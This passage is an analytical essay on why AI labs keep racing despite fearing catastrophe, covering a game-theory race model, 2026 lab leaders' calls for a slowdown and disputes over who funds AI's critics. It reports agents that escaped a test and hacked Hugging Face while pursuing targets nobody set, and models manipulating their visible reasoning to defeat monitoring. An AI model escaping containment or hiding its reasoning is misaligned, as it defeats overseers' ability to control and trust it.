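People can fear what they are doing and hurry to do it anyway. A fishing captain may know that the cod in his bay will be gone in a few years if everyone keeps catching them at the present rate. He still sets out before dawn, because other boats will catch any fish he leaves. He isn't hiding what he believes, and he has made no pact with the other captains. He might vote for a quota that cut his own catch, as long as it bound the others too.

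Many observers think AI companies are in roughly this position, and several of the companies' leaders agree. But this is the most flattering of the four accounts for the leaders, and much of the evidence for it comes from them and their staff.

### Why people at the labs keep building

The journalist Jasmine Sun has been interviewing researchers at the leading labs, off the record, about what they expect AI to do to the world. She described their answers on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. When she asked what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school, almost all of them said they had no idea and didn't expect many jobs to be left. Sun also said it is not uncommon for lab researchers to think AI has something like a 10 percent chance of killing everybody. She said she probably wouldn't build a technology if she believed that about it, so she asked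 them why they did.

More often, they told her that AI, if it goes well, will cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from work they dislike. Others thought that someone was bound to build it: "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." A worried researcher at Anthropic might reason that OpenAI, xAI and Google would keep competing if Anthropic left, and that by staying, the researcher can at least help make a safer product.

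Money is also a motive. Sun has met many young workers who fear that AI will make labor nearly worthless and think that owning shares in a lab is the only way to keep any economic power. A friend studying AI at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's doctoral cohort had decided to graduate early to take jobs at labs. The same person may want to cure cancer, think the technology is inevitable and want to be rich when it arrives, and may not know which of these is her main reason for doing the work.

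Sun doesn't name the people she interviewed or say how many there were, and some were her friends. But she heard their answers herself, whereas the stories that Steven Bartlett and Tristan Harris told about executives were mostly secondhand.

A few of the people Sun met do not seem to be racing reluctantly. One told her that while everyone else at a conference was worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, he worried more that "the monkeys" would still be in charge. Competitive pressure doesn't explain why someone would welcome humans losing control. When Qureshi suggested that such talk might be posturing, Sun agreed that she had to allow for exaggeration. She thinks the view is uncommon inside the labs, though she has heard it from influential people.

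### "If we stop, someone less careful wins"

The argument that Sun's researchers give in a sentence needs several premises:

1. Someone will soon build extremely powerful AI, whether or not we take part.
2. The outcome depends heavily on how careful the leading developers are.
3. We are more careful than the companies that would take our place.
4. Only a company near the front can influence the outcome.
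5. Our caution reduces the danger by more than our presence in the race adds to it.

If all five are true, a company that fears AI should keep building it, and fast enough to stay near the front.

The computer scientist Jeff Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, relies mostly on the first premise. He recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, and he writes that he has lost sleep over the dangers for more than a decade. He thinks self-improving AI is inevitable and its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, so the best thing he can do is help make it safe. He also expects the same methods to help find and fix dangerous flaws in AI models.

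Even if powerful AI is inevitable, its arrival date may not be. If a leading lab's departure would delay it by two years, that could matter a great deal, since Dario Amodei himself now argues that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Clune also doesn't discuss whether one more company in the race will make the others hurry, the subject of the last premise.

The third premise can't be true of every company that relies on it. If the staff of five labs all believe their own lab is the most careful, at least four of those beliefs are false. And a lab that must stay near the front can't be much slower than its fastest rival, so the least careful competitor partly determines how careful the others can be.

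### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, models mathematically how such a race could go wrong. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. None of them is malicious, and all would rather avoid a disaster.

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and is otherwise safe, whatever precautions the other teams chose.

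A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e measures hostility between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But if it was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, the cut makes disaster more likely by ε. The team will keep cutting until the gain, ε × s × e/µ, equals the loss, ε/n. That gives

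s = µ ÷ (e × n)

unless the result is above 1, in which case every team takes full precautions. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. With µ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
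|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more hostility between them and, less obviously, more information about each other's capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team's precautions equal its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of hostility, up to a maximum of 1. At full hostility, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses precautions of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. A team that can't see how close its rivals are doesn't have this reason to reduce its precautions.

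There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Adding teams can therefore make the race safer when µ is high. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when hostility and µ are both low.

Nobody has measured e or µ for the real labs, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts. The model also has a single winner and a single moment of danger, whereas real labs release one system after another and learn from what goes wrong. The model does show that identical teams, all of which want to avoid disaster, can make disaster likely without any secret or plot.

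It also shows that having rivals isn't enough to make a team cut its precautions. A team with e = 0 gains nothing by beating an equally careful rival, so it has no reason to take the risk. A real lab that cuts corners to win must therefore want something from winning, such as money or glory, or believe that its rivals would misuse the technology or handle it less carefully. A lab that says only that it had to keep up hasn't explained which of these reasons it had.

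### When staying in is the best single choice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if their lab alone stops, 18 percent if it stays in the race, and 5 percent if every lab slows down. They can't order their rivals to slow down, so they choose between 20 percent and 18 percent, and stay in the race. If the leaders of every other lab make the same choice, everyone faces an 18 percent risk, although all the leaders would prefer 5 percent.

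Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name for this kind of trap. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even when the other cooperates. Whether the labs are in one depends on a fourth number, the risk if one lab races while the others slow down. Suppose it is 8 percent. A lab that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would then prefer the 5 percent risk of a joint slowdown, and would keep to it if it had good evidence that the others were doing the same. A lab that would accept the extra three percentage points of risk for a chance to win the market is in a true prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty would stop it from racing.

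By the lab's own figures, the case for staying in the race is also weaker than it looks. If q is the chance that the other labs would follow if this one stopped first, the risk from stopping is 5q + 20(1 − q) percent. That is below the 18 percent risk from staying in whenever q is above about 13 percent. If racing on has no chance of leading to a joint slowdown, the leaders should stop unless they are fairly sure nobody would follow.

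A lab can also do better than either stopping or racing by promising to slow down if the others do, with inspections to verify compliance. If the others accept, the risk falls from 18 percent to 5 percent, and if they refuse, the lab is still in the race and the risk is unchanged. A company that says it is trapped but has never made such an offer has overlooked an option that would have risked very little.

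### What the leaders wrote in September 2026

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described this competitive pressure in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). *An Alien Mind* is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly do the work of building their successors. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research toward this because it believes doing so is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He added that he was not saying the field should collectively speed up this research by a large amount.

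He gave technical reasons for alarm. He reported that OpenAI could rely less and less on one of its main safety methods, reading the reasoning a model writes out before answering, because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He concluded that no lab had solved these problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

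Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep developing AI quickly is the need for AI that can defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems before attackers get better models. But he warned against using that as an excuse for recklessness. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, and he said OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling when necessary.

Sam Altman said OpenAI had already paused its own training once, after July's security breach, in which its agents escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So a lab can pause training even if its competitors don't, at least briefly and after an alarming incident.

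Six days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face attack had also shown a large group of agents pursuing targets that nobody had given them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could take over the internet, and he urged every company to act as if the attack had been its own. His plan has three parts:

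- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside inspectors the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever the others did.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
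- **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and take seriously how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

Only the first part, inviting inspectors, bound Anthropic immediately, and it doesn't slow development. Still, if the labs mostly lack evidence about one another, inspectors are a sensible place to start. In the race model, knowing how capable a rival is makes matters worse, so the inspectors would need to show that a company is being careful without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough.

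Amodei acknowledged a limit to the second part of his plan. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed down more, those countries would pull ahead. This is close to the model's result that a leader's caution depends on its lead. If the American lead is shorter than the year or two he wants for safety research, his plan can't provide that time without China's cooperation.

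*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies to the essay came within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

Agreeing on social media is easy, even for someone insincere. A costly signal, an act that an insincere person would be unlikely to take because of the expense, is better evidence. Altman may have sent one that day, when Fortune released an interview in which he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a share sale can be expensive. But AI stocks fell during that month's wave of warnings, so a company with no interest in safety might also have waited.

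That night, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, everyone would know the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season psyop. But a refusal wouldn't show whether a lab was sincere, because a sincere lab that expects its rivals to overtake it won't slow down alone any more than one that is only pretending to worry. Sacks had spent the day promoting the argument that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up.

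A fairer test would be to offer each company a slowdown that binds its rivals equally, with inspectors to enforce it. A company that is racing only because of the others should accept. If it kept raising new objections as earlier ones were answered, that would be good evidence that competitive pressure was not its real reason.

### An estimate that suits the estimator

In the worked case, the argument for staying in the race depends on the lab's own estimates that the risk of catastrophe is 18 percent if it stays in and 20 percent if it leaves. If the true risk with the lab in the race is 21 percent, it should stop. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely, and a company that enjoys building AI and expects to make a fortune from it will be inclined to settle on the lower number.

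This can happen without anyone lying. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of volunteers the papers from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One volunteer played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they tried to negotiate a settlement. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for being close. Plaintiffs guessed much higher than defendants, although both had read the same papers. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of those who learned them afterwards.

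The leaders of an AI company have long been used to their role. When they read each new safety result, they already know which conclusion would let them continue, and they can still be sincere about what they find in it.

Amodei's change of mind about slowing down shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge leaders' motives. He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is reasonable and may be correct, but each opinion was also convenient for Anthropic when he held it. The company was trying to catch up with OpenAI in 2023 and was at the front of the field by 2026, and a slowdown suits a company at the front better than one that is behind.

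Self-interest can also distort the other estimates, including the chance that rivals would follow if one lab stopped. The obvious remedy is to have people with nothing at stake make the estimates. Inspectors with an employee's access to several labs could compare how careful each one is, and so check the premise each lab finds easiest to believe, that it is more careful than its rivals.

### What pressure excuses

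Competitive pressure can explain what a company does without justifying it. The people who would die in a catastrophe have not agreed to an 18 percent risk, and it is little comfort to them that the risk would have been 20 percent if the company had quit. Each lab also adds to the pressure on the others. When OpenAI releases a stronger model because Anthropic is close behind, Anthropic's leaders have more reason to hurry.

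The companies also have more freedom than they would if competition trapped them. Sun points out that so few people can build the most advanced AI that some very large decisions depend on their personal beliefs. Her example is Anthropic, which refuses to sell to Chinese companies even though it could make money by doing so. A company that can give up that revenue on principle can presumably afford to act on some of its other principles when doing so would lose it money.

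A lab that could coordinate with its rivals but doesn't try can't claim that they forced it to race. Similarly, a fishing captain who says competition forces him to overfish loses that excuse if he campaigns against a quota the harbor council proposes, or if he never asks the other captains what limit they would accept.

How much AI companies can coordinate depends partly on the US government. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. Nine days later, KTRH ran the headline *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026). By 22 September he was telling the companies that the government "cannot absolve you of responsibility", according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026).

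These statements are consistent, since a company may be free to stop even if the government doesn't want the country to. Bessent holds the labs responsible for the danger but rules out the national pause that would make it safer for any of them to stop. That supports their claim to be under pressure, but it doesn't excuse a company from steps that need no national pause, such as admitting inspectors or publishing the terms on which it would slow down.

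Bessent's premise about China may also be wrong. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones, and a slowdown would leave them with weaker models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. If so, the American lead would shrink more slowly than Bessent fears, though Chinese researchers could still make discoveries of their own.

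Washington also has not found out what China would accept. The two governments agreed in September to hold talks on advanced AI. On 10 November Bessent said they would set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents and would compare ways of testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow development. A week later President Trump rejected global regulation of AI while President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's statement, like Altman's, does not bind him to anything, and cooperating on safety is much less than agreeing to pause, but his statement makes it harder to treat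 a Chinese refusal as a known fact.

Some people who worry about AI gave up on coordination without trying it. Katja Grace, who ran surveys of AI researchers, makes fun of them in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She writes that they are confident enough to think they might build a machine that remakes the world as a paradise, yet consider it delusional to hope that many people could agree to slow down. A more cautious essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is fairly pessimistic about regulation within a single country and more so about international agreements. But it warns against ruling out an enormous effort, because political will could change quickly once AI starts to transform people's lives.

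The labs' employees asked for that effort in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement that the subscribers' lawsuit cites. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and Pachocki was among the 1,171 people who signed it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, also signed, and added that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved.

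## The view that the critics of AI are the conspiracy

Within a few months in 2026, employees of rival labs, some of the labs' chief executives and several charities asked for slower AI development. People who think the danger is imaginary naturally wonder who organized them. Some blame wealthy donors, and others blame China or a business rival such as Elon Musk. President Trump said there was a conspiracy but did not name anyone in it.

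### Trump's six posts

RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that Trump published six posts about AI on 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei's essay. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the fear of AI was even wilder than the "Global Warming Scam" or the claims about his links to Russia. *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own* (Ewall-Wice, 2026) quotes his post alleging "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". Trump wrote that only China was happy about it, and he told "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.

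The only critic Trump named was Amodei, whom he accused of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". Ewall-Wice took him to mean that Amodei and others who had raised the alarm were traitors. That is a natural reading, but Trump never said who belonged to the conspiracy, what they had agreed to do or how he knew. He could have meant the heads of AI companies, people who live near data centers, officials who talk to reporters, or all of them.

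Trump offered almost no evidence. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reports Trump's claim that Xi Jinping, China's president, had "just announced" that Beijing would not obstruct AI. Trump didn't say where Xi had announced this. The day before, China's minister of state security had warned that AI endangered his own country's security. China may well be pleased when Americans oppose data centers, but that doesn't show that China caused the opposition.

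Trump did ask one good question: when had the leaders of an industry ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy"? If the rules really would ruin the companies, asking for them is evidence that the leaders mean what they say, though ABC News presented the question as a criticism of their business sense. The claim that regulation would bankrupt the companies also contradicts David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own advantage.

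His tone later softened, and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He was still as enthusiastic about the technology, and Porter (2026), in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders*, describes him praising the "riches" of AI just after his party's defeat in the midterm elections. Accepting guardrails is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax, but it provides no evidence for the alleged conspiracy, whose members have still not been named.

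### Is China behind it?

Other Republicans have made more specific accusations. In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party", which he said was trying to manipulate American opinion on data centers. He also granted that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources (IANS, *US Senator seeks probe into China-linked AI campaign*, 2026). In September two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, alleged that China was working through tax-exempt organizations and social media (Nomani and Mizell, *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*, 2026).

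Musk's social network X said in August that it had found a large network of Chinese bots spreading messages against data centers. Gizmodo's *Trump to communities fighting data centers* (2026) points out that X has staked its future on such centers. That is a reason to ask X for the data behind its claim, but the claim could still be true. A government that secretly ran thousands of fake American accounts would be conspiring in the ordinary sense.

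But a bot network could exist and have little to do with the opposition. *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (Hampton, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 71 percent of Americans, including 63 percent of Republicans, opposed a data center in their area. In November voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Cotton's own letter gives an ordinary explanation, which is that people worry about their electricity bills and their water. Showing that the bots mattered would require evidence that opposition grew faster where people saw the messages than in similar places where they didn't.

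The investor Kevin O'Leary claimed that China was paying people to protest against a data center he planned in Utah. Hampton reports that O'Leary later conceded he had "no evidence", and that two groups he had named sued him and Fox for defamation.

### A field with one main donor

The case against the donors is much better documented. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Some concluded that they should try to prevent an AI catastrophe. The largest funder of that work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

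That same November, a month after accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development. She traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. She concluded that the movement was "a top down one".

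Estimates of the donors' total spending differ by more than a factor of ten. In *2023*, a Techdirt review of that year's panic over AI, Weiss-Blatt put it at half a billion dollars since 2014. A 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, put it at $5.9 billion, with $37.8 billion more pledged, according to Lydia Moynihan of the New York Post.

The figures probably differ mostly in what they include. *Longtermist Funders*, a page on the unofficial reference site Longterm Wiki, says Coefficient Giving has made more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, of which $336 million went to AI safety. The $5.9 billion total therefore probably includes a lot of money for other causes, such as global health. The page also says the $336 million is about 60 percent of the field's outside funding, which would put all outside funding at about $560 million, close to Weiss-Blatt's earlier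 figure.

If 60 percent is roughly correct, the concentration of funding is a real problem. A researcher who depends on one foundation for the next grant may hesitate to publish a paper arguing that the foundation's main worry is overblown. Young people also choose careers partly based on which work is funded. A field can drift toward its donor's opinions in this way without anyone ordering it to, so outsiders are right to give agreement among its researchers somewhat less weight.

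But the donors did not hide the money. Weiss-Blatt took her 2023 figures from public databases and effective altruist organizations' own websites. The hundreds of groups on her map use similar language, but Roytburg notes that they aren't necessarily coordinating. Shared grants and ideas would produce that similarity even without a plan.

Sacks also claimed that the money had changed public opinion. He cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2025 gives the same two figures, along with 40 percent for Canada and 36 percent for the Netherlands. Even if donors in California turned Americans against AI, something else must explain the lower figure in the Netherlands.

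Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made another good objection to Roytburg. He said most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". They worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If a billion-dollar campaign about extinction had caused the public's fears, we would expect people to worry mainly about extinction.

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and believes technology has drastically improved human well-being. Critics can dispute that description, fault the organization's priorities, or say that one couple should not have so much influence over a field, without supposing that Open Philanthropy is lying.

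### Planned publicity

Some critics look at how the warnings spread rather than who paid for them. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the labs and that an experienced network helped publicize his resignation. Goertzel still thinks Coxon's fear is "heartfelt". He also reports that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, which would be expensive for a publicity stunt.

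If all of this is true, a group of people who believed in a danger planned how to warn the public about it. Charities that campaign against drunk driving do the same, and they also prefer to make announcements when reporters are paying attention. If the news coverage led many people to think Coxon had suddenly become alarmed at work, that impression was wrong, and Goertzel is right to correct it.

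Paid messages are more worrying. *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, from the investors' newsletter TWiST Ticker, summarizes a Washington Post investigation of safety groups that work with influencers, including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. If a campaign paid for an influencer's video and the influencer didn't say so, viewers have reason to feel deceived, even if the campaign was sincere.

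### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the most detailed investigation of the donors' political influence. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022 and given nearly $3 million for its first fellows. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for government staff in this way.

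The placements were influential. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a license to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon and the State Department.

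Open Philanthropy had also given large sums to the institutions that advise Washington:

| Recipient | Grants that Politico reported |
|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million before its 2019 launch, $42 million in 2021 |
| RAND Corporation | $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity in 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 extinction statement | $5.2 million in 2022 |

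Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. He said fellows should not work on issues in which the organization paying them has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask where the money came from.

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks. But in a document from August 2022, the program said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued ideological diversity.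 Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from its original funder.

The article also reports that in April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing AI to several people in another funder's network and asked them to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal was unfinished, which is an ordinary reason to keep a draft private. Still, if 40 staffers had already seen the proposal, the public had a reasonable interest in seeing it too.

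The email would meet Dentith's minimal definition of a conspiracy if the people who received it shared Alstott's plan, but so would most private work on a bill. The email is good evidence that people funded by Open Philanthropy lobbied for licensing, which several of them also did openly in testimony to Congress, but it isn't evidence that they thought the danger was invented.

Critics use the same facts to support opposite theories. The computer scientists Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that the network would help OpenAI and Anthropic, because licensing would shut out smaller competitors. Sacks thinks the network is holding American AI back. The donors did have ties to the labs. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He told Politico that he would put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and Levine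 called the idea that money motivated the donors "misguided". People can use the same grants to argue for a plot to help the labs or a plot against them, so the grants are poor evidence of either.

If the donors ever controlled Washington, they didn't keep that control. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a rival campaign led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch also involved. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said that advanced AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law was supposed to prevent.

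Safety groups may soon depend even more on the companies they criticize. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to help investigate the Hugging Face attack, with a $36 million grant. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026). Groups hoping for some of that money have a reason to soften their criticism of the labs, which is the opposite of what Sacks and Trump suspect.

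### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI was itself suspicious of its critics. It was trying to become a more conventional business, Musk was suing to stop it, and several small nonprofits were campaigning against the change. OpenAI's lawyers used the lawsuit to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized the company, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

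Encode, a group that advocates AI safety laws, received a subpoena from OpenAI in early August. OpenAI served a second on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally, according to Krietzberg (2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). On the evening of 19 August, a man with legal papers knocked at the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Johnston had helped publish a 50-page report on OpenAI's history (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

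OpenAI's subpoenas sought the identities of the groups' donors and all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. Johnston said OpenAI also wanted all his communications with journalists. Six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit. The seventh had filed a brief supporting Musk's side but denied any contact with him.

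The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas by saying that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether the critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI attorney, told reporters that the groups kept dodging "who is really funding them".

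This suspicion was better formed than Trump's because it specified who was supposedly behind the critics and what they were hiding, and bank records could disprove it. It also had some basis. Musk had a competing AI company, and in 2015 he had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety research, though he did so publicly. O'Leary was entitled to ask who pays for a campaign to change a company's legal structure.

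OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk was behind its critics, but its evidence that he was is much weaker. One of its clues was that the chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, another of the critics, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners turned out to be an elderly couple. The company's name is errant data in Keeley's sense, a coincidence that looks meaningful only to someone who already suspects Musk.

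OpenAI's demands also went further than its suspicion required. To find out whether Musk had paid the Midas Project, OpenAI needed only the group's donor records and any messages to or from Musk's people. The one-man watchdog's correspondence with reporters would mostly reveal what he was telling them about OpenAI. Particle News says that some of the groups later reported trouble getting insurance, and that some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic.

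The groups denied that Musk or Meta had funded them, and The Decoder called the suspected link to Musk unsubstantiated. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* found that the subpoenas were among the reasons nonprofit leaders were still uneasy about the company months later.

OpenAI's critics, in turn, suspected it of a hidden motive. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mocked the company for imagining a "vast conspiracy", then guessed that OpenAI did not believe in it and that the accusation was "presumably mostly or entirely an op". He may be right that the subpoenas were meant to intimidate, and their breadth is some evidence for it. But OpenAI was in a bitter lawsuit with a billionaire, and it could have sincerely come to suspect that he was behind its other critics.

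### The industry's own money

If opposition to AI is artificial because it is funded, then by the same reasoning so is support for AI. The biggest political spender on AI in the 2026 elections was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million, about twice what Coefficient Giving had spent on AI safety in 2024. An opinion article in Common Dreams later put the amount raised at $140 million. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife were also among the largest donors. *AI safety money floods into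 political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman later withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

AI safety groups and individual donors on the other side spent $48 million on the election cycle, according to Curi. Anthropic backs their main network, Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million and that the company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of that money went to elections.

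AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 congressional races. The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

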